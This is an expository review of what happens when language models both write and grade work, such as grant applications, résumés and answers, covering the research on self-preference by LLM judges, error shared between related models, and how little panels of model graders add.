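# Evaluation and feedback when the same kind of AI model writes and grades the work

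## What is assessment for, and what changes when models write and grade?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. People now use these models to write work that will be assessed, and assessors use them to grade it. The writer is the model that produced the work, alone or with a person. The grader is the model that scores, ranks or comments on the work, and research papers usually call it an "LLM judge". The writer and grader are often the same model or closely related models.

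The same kind of AI model both writes and grades work in several settings. AI developers use models' verdicts as rewards when they train new models. Scientists draft papers with models, and models write some of the peer reviews. Job applicants polish their résumés with the same tools that employers use for screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this overlap by experiment. Students write essays with models, and some teachers mark with them. Programmers send model-written code to model reviewers. An employee's self-assessment and the manager's reply may both come from a chatbot. This list is incomplete. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists 50 kinds of message and submission that AI has made easy to produce, from patent filings to public comments on regulations.

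Research grants are a useful example to follow in detail, because funders and researchers published a good deal of evidence about them in 2026.

### Five jobs

An assessment usually serves several purposes at once. *Evaluating Assessment Systems* distinguishes three, using the example of a school science exam. The exam ranks pupils by attainment, determines who may go on to the advanced course, and makes pupils study and teachers keep to the curriculum. The assessment researcher Paul Newton has counted 22 purposes. Mary James, in a seminar for Cambridge Assessment, warned that results fit for one purpose may be unfit for another.

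For a grant application, five jobs matter:

- measuring quality, which means estimating how good the proposed research is;
- selecting, since the money covers only some of the applications;
- helping the author improve, through comments the applicant can use next time;
- rewarding effort, so that careful preparation pays and people have a reason to do it;
- making someone answerable, so that a person or body can explain the judgement and has to stand by it.

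An assessment can serve one of these purposes without serving another. A funder can select proposals without measuring much, as some do by drawing lots among all those that clear a quality threshold. Measuring is the hardest of the five to check. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that grant quality has no gold standard. Experts disagree sharply, and judging proposals by their later results would penalize good ideas that failed through bad luck.

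### One application, four cases

In the first case, a person writes the application and people grade it. At UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees government research funding in the UK, expert reviewers score each application from 1 to 6. Panel members then read the reviews, give their own initial scores, and meet to agree a ranking. This process does all five jobs of assessment, though it measures roughly. Thelwall and colleagues examined 2,267 applications from 2023 and found an average rank correlation of 0.24 between reviewers, where 0 means unrelated orderings and 1 means identical ones. Panel members agreed more, at 0.38, but they had all read the same reviews, which probably pulled their scores together. The higher figure is therefore weak evidence that panels are more accurate.

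When a model writes all or much of the application and people still grade it, the panel remains answerable and its comments are as good as before, but the reward for effort suffers most. Geraint Rees of University College London told Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* that "the marginal cost of producing an application falls to zero" once AI agents can draft and submit on their own. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications to 12 funders grew by 57% between 2022 and 2025. Rees and a co-author think AI explains a significant part of this growth, though they allow for other causes. In *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health responded by limiting each investigator to six applications a year and refusing to consider any that AI substantially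 developed.

The effect on measuring and selecting is less clear. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, obtained confidential proposals, funded and unfunded, from two large US universities. They estimated from word patterns how much of each abstract a model had modified, and compared proposals by the same investigator. At NIH, proposals with high AI involvement were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with low involvement. At the National Science Foundation (NSF), they found no link. The NIH correlation is equally consistent with models helping people explain good ideas and with reviewers rewarding polish. Proposals with more AI involvement were also more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. Wording alone does not seem to explain this similarity, because the measure of distinctiveness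 barely changed when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021.

If polished prose becomes less informative, grant panels will rely more on other evidence. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect more weight on preliminary data and track record, both of which partly reflect earlier funding. They cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores, in which those just above the funding line received more than twice as much later funding as those just below it. Panels may therefore still be able to select among applicants, but by using a different measure that has its own faults.

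The study by Thelwall and colleagues comes close to the case where a person writes and a model grades, because its applications date from the year when AI use in proposals was only starting to rise. Scores from the best grader, Google's Gemma 3 27B, correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, a little below the 0.24 between reviewers. The correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, far below the 0.38 between panel members. The model saw only two sections of each application and was small by current standards, so a better-equipped grader might do better. Even these grades provide some measurement, perhaps enough to flag the weakest proposals or stand in for one reviewer, as the researchers suggest. The author still puts effort into the work, and comments become cheaper and faster to produce, though not necessarily better.

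This arrangement has run into trouble over who answers for a decision. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a research network that UKRI supports, had used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity call before any person read them. Ten days later, after a backlash, CRANE agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The Spanish funder La Caixa also uses models to pick out proposals with little chance, but people quickly check the rejections. That check probably adds only modestly to the cost, but it makes a large difference to rejected applicants, who can then point to a person who made the decision.

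In the last case, one model writes the application and another instance or model grades it. Selection still works in the limited sense that it quickly produces a ranked list. Comments can still improve the application, but the applicant may learn nothing if they pass them straight back to the writing model. Neither side has spent much effort, and each can blame its software for a bad result. The score measures how well the text fits the grading model's standard for a good application, and how closely that standard tracks good research is an open question. Qian and colleagues observed models as writers, and Thelwall and colleagues observed them as graders, but neither study covers the combination.

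Most funders have rules meant to avoid this last case. In the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*, revised in June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome and other UK funders let applicants use AI, even to help generate ideas, but not to produce whole sections without human involvement. They forbid reviewers to put applications into AI tools and promise human oversight of final decisions. UKRI has since announced a trial that will compare AI assessments of past applications with the panels' decisions. The older those applications are, the more the trial will test how a model grades people's writing, whereas funders will mostly receive applications written with AI from now on.

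Funders also cannot easily tell which case they are in. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words that models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded grants. Based on the excess over earlier years, Naser estimates that recent awards had substantial AI help in roughly 4 to 8% of cases at NSF, 3 to 7% at UKRI, and 1.4 to 3.7% at NIH. These estimates are lower bounds. The overused words have lately become rarer at NSF and UKRI, and Naser could not establish whether researchers use AI less or newer models write differently.

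### How a model grades

A grader receives the work and instructions, and returns a verdict. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work, C is the accompanying material (criteria, a model answer, examples), J is the grader and ŷ is the resulting score, preference or critique. The grader uses only x, C and what the model learned in training. If an applicant claims to have pilot data, such a grader can judge only whether the claim sounds plausible. The survey also covers newer graders that run code or look up sources before they decide. This gives them an outside check, meaning evidence that comes from neither the writer's text nor the grader's opinion.

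The simplest format is a score for one item. Thelwall and colleagues asked Gemma for each score up to ten times with slightly different wording and took the average, since four 4s and a 5 give more information than a single 4. The scores still bunched together. In one call, the human scores averaged 4.37 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Gemma's scores were useless as marks out of six but had some value as a ranking.

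A grader can instead choose the better of two items. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early and influential study of model graders, note that single scores may miss subtle differences between two answers and may shift when the grader changes. Comparisons also have drawbacks. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, and the largest call in the UK data, with 752 applications, had 282,376. The order of the items can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They dealt with this by asking twice, once in each order, and calling any inconsistent result a tie.

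A rubric breaks the judgement into criteria. The one in *SAGE* (2026), a system that prepares grant applications for expert review, has 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 aspects. An expert can then see which aspect lowered a score and correct it, which helps with feedback and answerability. But a more detailed rubric is also easier to write to.

### Passing good work and passing bad work

When we know which work is good, we can describe a grader that accepts or rejects work by its true-pass rate, the share of good work it accepts, and its false-pass rate, the share of bad work it accepts.

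If a grader reviews ten applications, five good and five bad, and accepts four of the good ones and two of the bad ones, its true-pass rate is 80% and its false-pass rate is 40%. A second grader that accepts all ten has a true-pass rate of 100%, but its false-pass rate is also 100%, so its verdicts give no information about which applications are good.

How likely a pass is to be deserved also depends on what share of the applications are good. In the example, four of the six accepted applications are good. Suppose applications become easier to write, and the grader now receives 100, of which only 10 are good. If it accepts good and bad applications at the same rates as before, it passes 8 good ones and 36 bad ones, so fewer than one in five of its passes is deserved.

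Zheng and colleagues found false passes when they had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions. With an ordinary prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced it to 3. Models have become far better at mathematics since 2023, so these counts are dated. But GPT-4 sometimes accepted a wrong answer to a problem it solved correctly when asked separately, so being able to solve a problem did not guarantee that it could grade answers to it.

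### How alike are the writer and the grader?

"The same AI" can mean at least four things. The weights in the table are the numbers that a model learns in training.

| Relation | What writer and grader share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The weights, and every instruction, draft and assumption already in the chat | Little beyond the request to grade |
| Same model, new conversation | The weights | The assumptions made while writing, unless the work itself repeats them |
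| Same family, such as Gemma 3 in its smaller and larger versions | The developer, and usually much of the training data and method | Size and ability |
| Different families with similar training | Much of the same public text, and broadly similar methods | The developer, the choice of data, the later stages of training |

A finding about one row may not hold for another. Xu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested preferred résumés they had written to human-written ones of similar quality. When the other résumé came from a different model, the results were mixed, and some models showed no consistent preference. Compared with applicants who use the same AI product as the employer, those who use a different one may therefore lose little, while those who use none may lose a lot.

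### Three ways to an undeserved score

A grader may give a weak application a high mark because of self-preference, which means favouring its own output over equally good output from another source. To test for this, researchers need to hold quality fixed and change only who wrote the text.

Another problem is shared error. Suppose the writer uses a mistaken rule to calculate how many participants a trial needs, and the grader relies on the same rule. The application passes, but this isn't favouritism, because it would pass just as easily if a person had made the mistake. When two models accept the same false claim, their false agreement looks the same as confirmation from outside. Detecting it requires testing both models on questions with known answers to see whether they get the same ones wrong.

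The remaining possibility is that somebody shaped the work to win the score. An applicant can have the writer produce twenty drafts, run each past a grader, and submit the one with the highest mark. The mark is a proxy score, a measurable stand-in for the quality the funder cares about, and it can rise without the quality improving (Goodhart's law). Applicants have long written for the tastes of human panels, but they could not test twenty drafts on a panel in an afternoon.

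The distinction matters when a funder looks for a remedy. Switching to a grader from another model family may well remove self-preference, but it removes a shared error only if the new grader doesn't make the same mistake. It does little about an applicant who can get access to the new grader and practise on it too.

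## Do models favour their own work?

Researchers began to suspect self-preference soon after they started using language models to score other models' answers. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) was an early attempt to find out whether a model prefers text it wrote because it recognises the text as its own.

### Recognising and preferring

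Panickssery and colleagues had three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Llama 2) summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then saw its own summary next to one by another model or a person, without being told who wrote which. In one run it had to choose the better summary, and in another it had to identify its own. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly when a person had written the other one.

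The researchers had no human ratings to show which summaries were better, so they compared how often each model in a pair chose its own. Suppose GPT-4 chooses its own summary over GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases, and GPT-3.5 chooses its own over GPT-4's in 50%. If both graders agreed about quality, the two shares would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so at least one grader favours its own summaries. In the experiment, the shares for each pair of models did add up to more than 100%. This is decent evidence of bias, but it doesn't show which grader is biased. It's also possible that the models apply different standards for a good summary and that each writes to its own standard.

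Panickssery and colleagues then changed the models' ability to recognise their own text. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training to pick out their own summaries, using summaries of 500 articles. Both models became more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their accuracy. Models given extra training on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the number of vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers took this as a sign that recognition causes preference, but accepted that a correlation could not prove it. It also seems possible that a model that has learned to pick its own text from a pair keeps picking it when asked which text is better.

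The preferences also depended on the order of the two summaries. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 reversed it 89% of the time. Llama 2's self-preference was therefore a slight lean that appeared only after averaging over both orders.

### Earned and unearned credit

A model may also prefer its own answer because the answer is better. To separate merit from bias, researchers need an independent verdict on each pair of answers, such as an answer key or a panel of uninvolved graders. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, use such verdicts to split the bias into two parts:

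Bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Accuracy is the share of comparisons that the grader's own answer deserves to win. Unearned credit is how often the grader votes for its own answer when that answer deserves to lose. It resembles a false-pass rate for the grader's own work. Unrecognised merit is how often the grader votes against its own answer when that answer deserves to win.

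Suppose a grader makes 100 comparisons and deserves to win 60 of them, so its accuracy is 0.6. It votes for its own right answers 90% of the time, which gives it 54 votes and misses 6 deserved wins. It votes for its own wrong answers 40% of the time, which adds 16 undeserved votes. It therefore votes for itself 70 times, 10 more than it should. The formula gives the same result: 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

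The two kinds of error offset each other, so a grader's bias can be near zero even when it gives a good deal of unearned credit. If this grader had missed 16 of its deserved wins instead of 6, its bias would have been zero, but it would still have passed 16 bad answers. Most later work therefore concentrates on unearned credit.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, measured both kinds of preference on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. The better a model was at a task, the more often it preferred its own answers, and it was usually right to. On mathematics questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B, the strongest model tested, was right about 97% of the times it chose its own answer.

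The 97% figure is weak evidence that the grader judges well, because a grader that always voted for itself without reading anything would get the same figure if it happened to be right in 97% of those comparisons. Cases where the grader's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5 72B still voted for itself 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but in mathematics and factual knowledge they were more likely to prefer the wrong answers they did give.

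### Someone else's wrong answer

Even a figure of 86% does not necessarily show favouritism. A grader that gets a question wrong will probably struggle to judge answers to it, and may accept any answer similar to its own. A grader that decided by coin toss would give unearned credit 50% of the time without being biased.

Roytburg and colleagues introduced a control for this. For each question where the grader had given a wrong or inferior answer, they found another model that had also failed. They then had the grader compare that model's answer with the same rival answer as before. The question is equally hard, but neither answer is the grader's own. Self-preference is how much more likely the grader is to choose its own answer over the rival than to choose the other model's.

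Suppose the grader in the earlier example votes for other models' wrong answers 36% of the time. Self-preference then accounts for only 4 of its 40 percentage points of unearned credit, or fewer than two of its 16 unearned votes.

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, including those of Panickssery and Chen. Their results table covers 54 combinations of grader and task. Across the 50 that do not involve news summaries, subtracting the control reduces unearned credit by 89.6% on average. The abstract can be read as meaning that 89.6% of the measured self-preference survives, but the table supports the introduction, where the researchers attribute that share to the graders' uncertainty. Some statistically significant self-preference remains in 28 of the 54 combinations.

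The average hides large differences between graders, as a few of the combinations show:

| Grader and task | Votes for own wrong or inferior answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B, programming | 15.3% | 0.5 points |
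| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 40.8% | −1.6 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Larger models tend to keep more of their self-preference, as Chen and colleagues had also found. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were both less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior summaries. This raises some doubt about the earlier work on recognition, which used the same kind of material. However, GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior, after a small check against human judgement, and another grader might have sorted them differently.

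The control is limited because it ensures only that both answers should have lost, and one may still be more wrong than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the grader's own, and separately by leaving out models from the same developer. Neither change affected the results much. Their tests seem to show that most of the older evidence reflected difficulty with hard questions. They also show that some fairly capable models still have a real preference for their own answers.

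### Equally good answers

Roytburg's control deals with bad answers, but grant panels and employers more often choose between several good ones. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested this kind of choice with 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated answers within a quarter of a point of each other as equal in quality. They then counted how often each grader chose its own answer in both orders the pair was shown, and subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own.

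Eight models favoured their own work, nine disfavoured it, and three showed no clear lean. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive bias, at 31 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest negative bias, at 23 points. People sorting deliberately difficult cases agreed with the "equal quality" label about 80% of the time, so the pairs were reasonably well matched. However, GPT-5 and Gemini decided which answers counted as equal, and a grader with different standards could rate its own answer higher or lower because of those standards rather than bias.

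In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and found a more uniform pattern. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, each answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, with the order shuffled and the names of the models that wrote them hidden.

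Their main measure compares the ranks that different graders gave the same answer. It is the average rank from the seven other graders minus the rank from the answer's own writer, so a positive result means the writer placed the answer closer to first than the others did. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the others ranked them at about 4.7, a difference of nearly three places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The smallest effect was 0.32 places, for Qwen 3.8 27B.

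Unlike simpler measures, this one doesn't overstate self-preference when a model's answers are good. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competition, but the other graders also ranked Opus first overall, and its self-preference was a moderate 0.97 places. Scores can also understate self-preference when a grader is strict. GPT-5.6 Terra, probably a strict marker in general, scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other graders did, but ranked them more than two places higher.

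One reason for caution about the average of 1.22 is that random ranking can look like self-preference. A grader that ranked at random would put its own answers at 4.5 on average, which would seem too favourable if they deserved seventh place. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers and had modest positive results, so noise may explain some or all of their apparent bias. Noise cannot explain the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the other models placed its answers near the middle.

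The other reason is that Ansari's measure would record self-preference even if a model were only applying unusual standards to every answer. A physician who thinks every answer should name the clinical trial behind it, for example, will write that way and will rank such answers highly whoever wrote them. Whether a model's unusual standards are mistaken is a medical question, and the study's blind review by physicians was incomplete when the results came out. Either way, using a single grader to compare models gives the grader's own developer an advantage.

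The effect was about half as large when the models ranked simulated consultations with patients. It ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the models saw, and did not clearly vary by medical specialty.

### One model or the whole family?

If the advantage comes from shared style or standards, related models should benefit too. Ansari and colleagues found that graders ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. That figure includes each grader's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show whether graders also favour a sibling model's answer.

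*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did separate the two, in an unusual setting. It tests whether models can write Chinese stories in which people switch into English at believable moments. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded the stories, and three people also rated 324 of them. The researchers subtracted the human score from each model's score to see where that model was too generous.

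On short stories, GPT-5.6 Sol over-scored its own work by 0.45 points out of 20, compared with how it scored other families' stories. It over-scored stories by two other GPT models by 0.52 points. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance, so GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have favoured its whole family. Half a point is about a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models on the short stories. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers dropped GPT's scores for GPT-family stories.

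The evidence is limited in places. Only 15 of the rated short stories were Sol's own, and the estimates for long stories were too imprecise to rule out a bias of a point or more in either direction. DeepSeek also showed no sign of favouring itself. But the comparison with human scores makes this one of the better tests of whether models favour their own family.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for captions in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models that can process images wrote captions for 4,500 pictures, then scored their own and each other's captions. After the researchers adjusted for how generous each grader was and how highly each writer scored overall, all twelve models favoured their own captions. Some related models also favoured one another, notably in the LLaVA family of open models. The researchers suspect that reused components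 and overlapping training data are responsible, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, models with different brand names could favour one another because they were trained in similar ways.

### Why it happens

Uncertainty probably explains most of the apparent self-preference in the older tests with right and wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that a grader's votes were about as uncertain when the wrong answer was its own as when it was another model's. Uncertainty does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol moves its own answers up three places, or why it rates GPT-family stories more favourably than human readers do.

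Familiar style is a more likely cause of what remains. A language model assigns a probability to each word it reads, and text it might have written itself gets high probabilities. Ansari and colleagues cite a study by Wataoka and colleagues, which found that graders score such predictable text more highly than people do. This could also explain why models favour the work of sibling models, and it doesn't require the grader to know who wrote the text.

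It also fits a broader preference for model-written text. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, two research papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models chose the item with the model-written description more often than human raters did. The human ratings give some check on whether the model's descriptions were simply better. Panickssery and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their summaries, where the human version fared worst. A person who writes without a model may therefore be at a disadvantage even when the grader does not favour its own text in particular, which is relevant to the résumé results of Xu and colleagues.

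In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to remove style altogether. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 ready-made story elements, such as a setting or an event, and repeated this 30 times. The models then scored the resulting sets from 1 to 7. No model had written any of the words, but each had recognisable habits of choice. A simple program could identify which model had chosen a set about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

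With no labels attached, seven of the ten models gave their own sets higher average scores. The difference disappeared when Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each grader, but only if they also excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same marks, or used a statistical model that let the effect vary between graders. They read this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a model's own choices should have been familiar to it. That reading seems too strong. Their test counts against a preference for familiar ideas, but it removed familiar wording, which is the source of the effect according to the style explanation.

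In a second experiment, the grader was told that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was false half the time. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with the "other" label. The true source of the selection made no difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten graders gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's.

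The researchers repeated the labelling test on research proposals, which are closer to the work that funders assess. The effect on the overall score was smaller, at about 0.2 points out of 10. The effect on feasibility was reversed, with graders rating proposals labelled as their own slightly less feasible.

So a grader's belief about who wrote the work can change the score, which gives some support to the recognition explanation but doesn't show that graders recognise unlabelled text in practice. Ansari and colleagues found that naming the writers weakened self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. This may conflict with Chae's result less than it seems to, because Chae's label identified the work as the grader's own, whereas Ansari's gave a product name such as "gpt-5.6-sol", and a model may not connect its own product name with itself. When Panickssery's team attached source labels to summaries,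 swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of articles but made no clear difference on the other.

### What reduces it

Hiding who wrote the work is easy and removes the effect of labels. In practice, this means asking for the grade in a new conversation, because the original chat shows that the model wrote the draft. Hiding names still leaves the style visible. The average of 1.22 places in the medical study came from graders that were not told whose answers they were ranking.

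Changing the grader's instructions has had mixed results. Ansari and colleagues found almost the same bias with a five-part rubric (1.22 places) as without one (1.26). This may be because their graders could ignore the rubric scores when producing the final ranking. Yang and colleagues used a stricter procedure, in which the grader chose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won overall. Among the models with a sizeable bias, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

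The evidence on longer reasoning is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues reported that graders were less likely to prefer their own wrong answers when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control, using five models on three tasks, and called the results inconsistent. Their tables are somewhat more encouraging. Reasoning lowered the excess preference for the grader's own wrong answers in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and task, including all five on factual questions. In mathematics the excess rose for three of the five models, and for Qwen2.5 14B it went from slightly below zero to 18 points. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions, so the comparison is rough. The models also date from 2024, before developers routinely trained models to reason at length, so these results don't establish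 how well the method works with current ones.

The most direct remedy is to use graders from several model families, so that each family's favouritism carries less weight. Koyama and colleagues combined several graders' caption scores, weighting them to match human judgements, and the combined scores were less biased than the individual graders' scores. An assessor who knows which model wrote the work can leave that family off the panel, as Jiang and colleagues did in their check on the story rankings. Funders and employers usually don't know, so a mixed panel is more realistic for them, though its members may still overlook the same mistakes.

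## Does a similar model miss the writer's mistakes?

Mixing model families reduces self-preference, but it may not remove errors the models share, such as the mistaken rule for trial size in the earlier example. Two models that agree may have made the same mistake, so the value of their agreement depends on how often they fail on the same items.

### The chance that both are wrong

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the rate of false agreement, meaning the share of false claims that both models accept:

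False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false-pass rates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from the models tending to fail on the same claims.

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. The formula then reduces to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | False claims that both models accept | Share of the first model's errors that the second repeats |
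|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10.0% | 100% |

Out of 1,000 false claims, the first model accepts 100. An independent second model would expose 90 of those mistakes by disagreeing, but one whose errors have a correlation of 0.36 with the first model's would expose only about 58. Both models have the same accuracy in every row, so an assessor could not detect this difference from accuracy figures alone.

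Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They had 15 open models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true or false. The datasets included simple factual statements, common misconceptions and film reviews. They read each model's verdict both from its yes-or-no answer and with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the model's internal activity. The family comparison used the probes.

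### Why another family helps so little

Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe, and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. The share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

The main reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement in these data. The rest is chance overlap between models that each make a fair number of mistakes, which switching to another model family doesn't reduce. If both models have a false-pass rate of 20%, false agreement is 9.8% at a correlation of 0.36 and 8.2% at 0.26. That 1.6-point reduction disappears if the model from the other family has a false-pass rate of 26%.

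The study's averages were affected in a similar way. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, the gain was about one point on the first probe, and there was none on the second. The one-point gain was no longer statistically clear when they compared only models of similar size.

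False agreement varied far more across individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%. An assessor will therefore learn more by testing a particular pair on claims with known answers than by checking whether the two models come from different companies.

In these tests, both models judged fixed claims that neither had written, and the researchers note that errors may correlate more when one model grades another's text. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it, so a grader that reasons before its verdict may have different error rates.

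### A consistency check that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires known answers, which assessors often lack. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without known answers by using pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a grader that accepts both must have accepted a false one.

Suppose two graders judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both graders also accept the true claim. The assessor can count these 6 contradictions, which proves that both graders accepted the false claim in at least 6% of the pairs. In the other 4 pairs, both graders accept the false claim and reject the true one. Those verdicts are consistent, so the assessor can't tell them apart from correct agreement.

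Models tend to answer yes too readily, which makes contradictions more common. After adjusting for this, the researchers found that the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' yes-or-no answers. The check works worst on graders that rarely contradict themselves, because nearly all their remaining mistakes are consistent, so a low count of contradictions is not evidence that the graders are right.

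A funder could ask one grader whether a proposed trial has enough participants and ask another, in a separate conversation, whether it has too few. The method is harder to apply to a broader judgement such as "This project is important", which has no clear opposite that must be true whenever the original is false.

### Nine graders, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much adding more graders helps when graders can fail together. The study used nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the graders decided whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

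The effective number of graders is the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the panel:

Effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so nine graders gave the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Five graders already gave about 2.0. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/φ, so at this correlation even a thousand graders would give no more than about 2.6.

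Kohli then compared the panel's majority vote with its best single member, and with a simulation of graders that had the same error rates but erred independently. The comparison covered two more sets of texts and a test of choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single grader | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the statement follow? (first set) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
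| Does the statement follow? (second set) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation is more plausible? | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best grader is a little unfair, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which grader was best. The panel also beat its average member, which scored about 67.5% on the first set. A panel is therefore still a reasonable precaution against picking a poor grader when an assessor has no marked examples, but it is far less reliable than one would expect from nine votes.

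The graders were also unanimously wrong far more often than independent graders would have been. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first set, and 29 of those verdicts (9.1%) were wrong. Independent graders would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

More complex ways of counting the votes barely helped. One method estimates each grader's reliability from the pattern of votes, and another gives more weight to graders with a better record on marked items. These two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent one. A method that accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items in the first set, so no weighting of their votes could reliably recover the right answer on those items. Asking the graders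 to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

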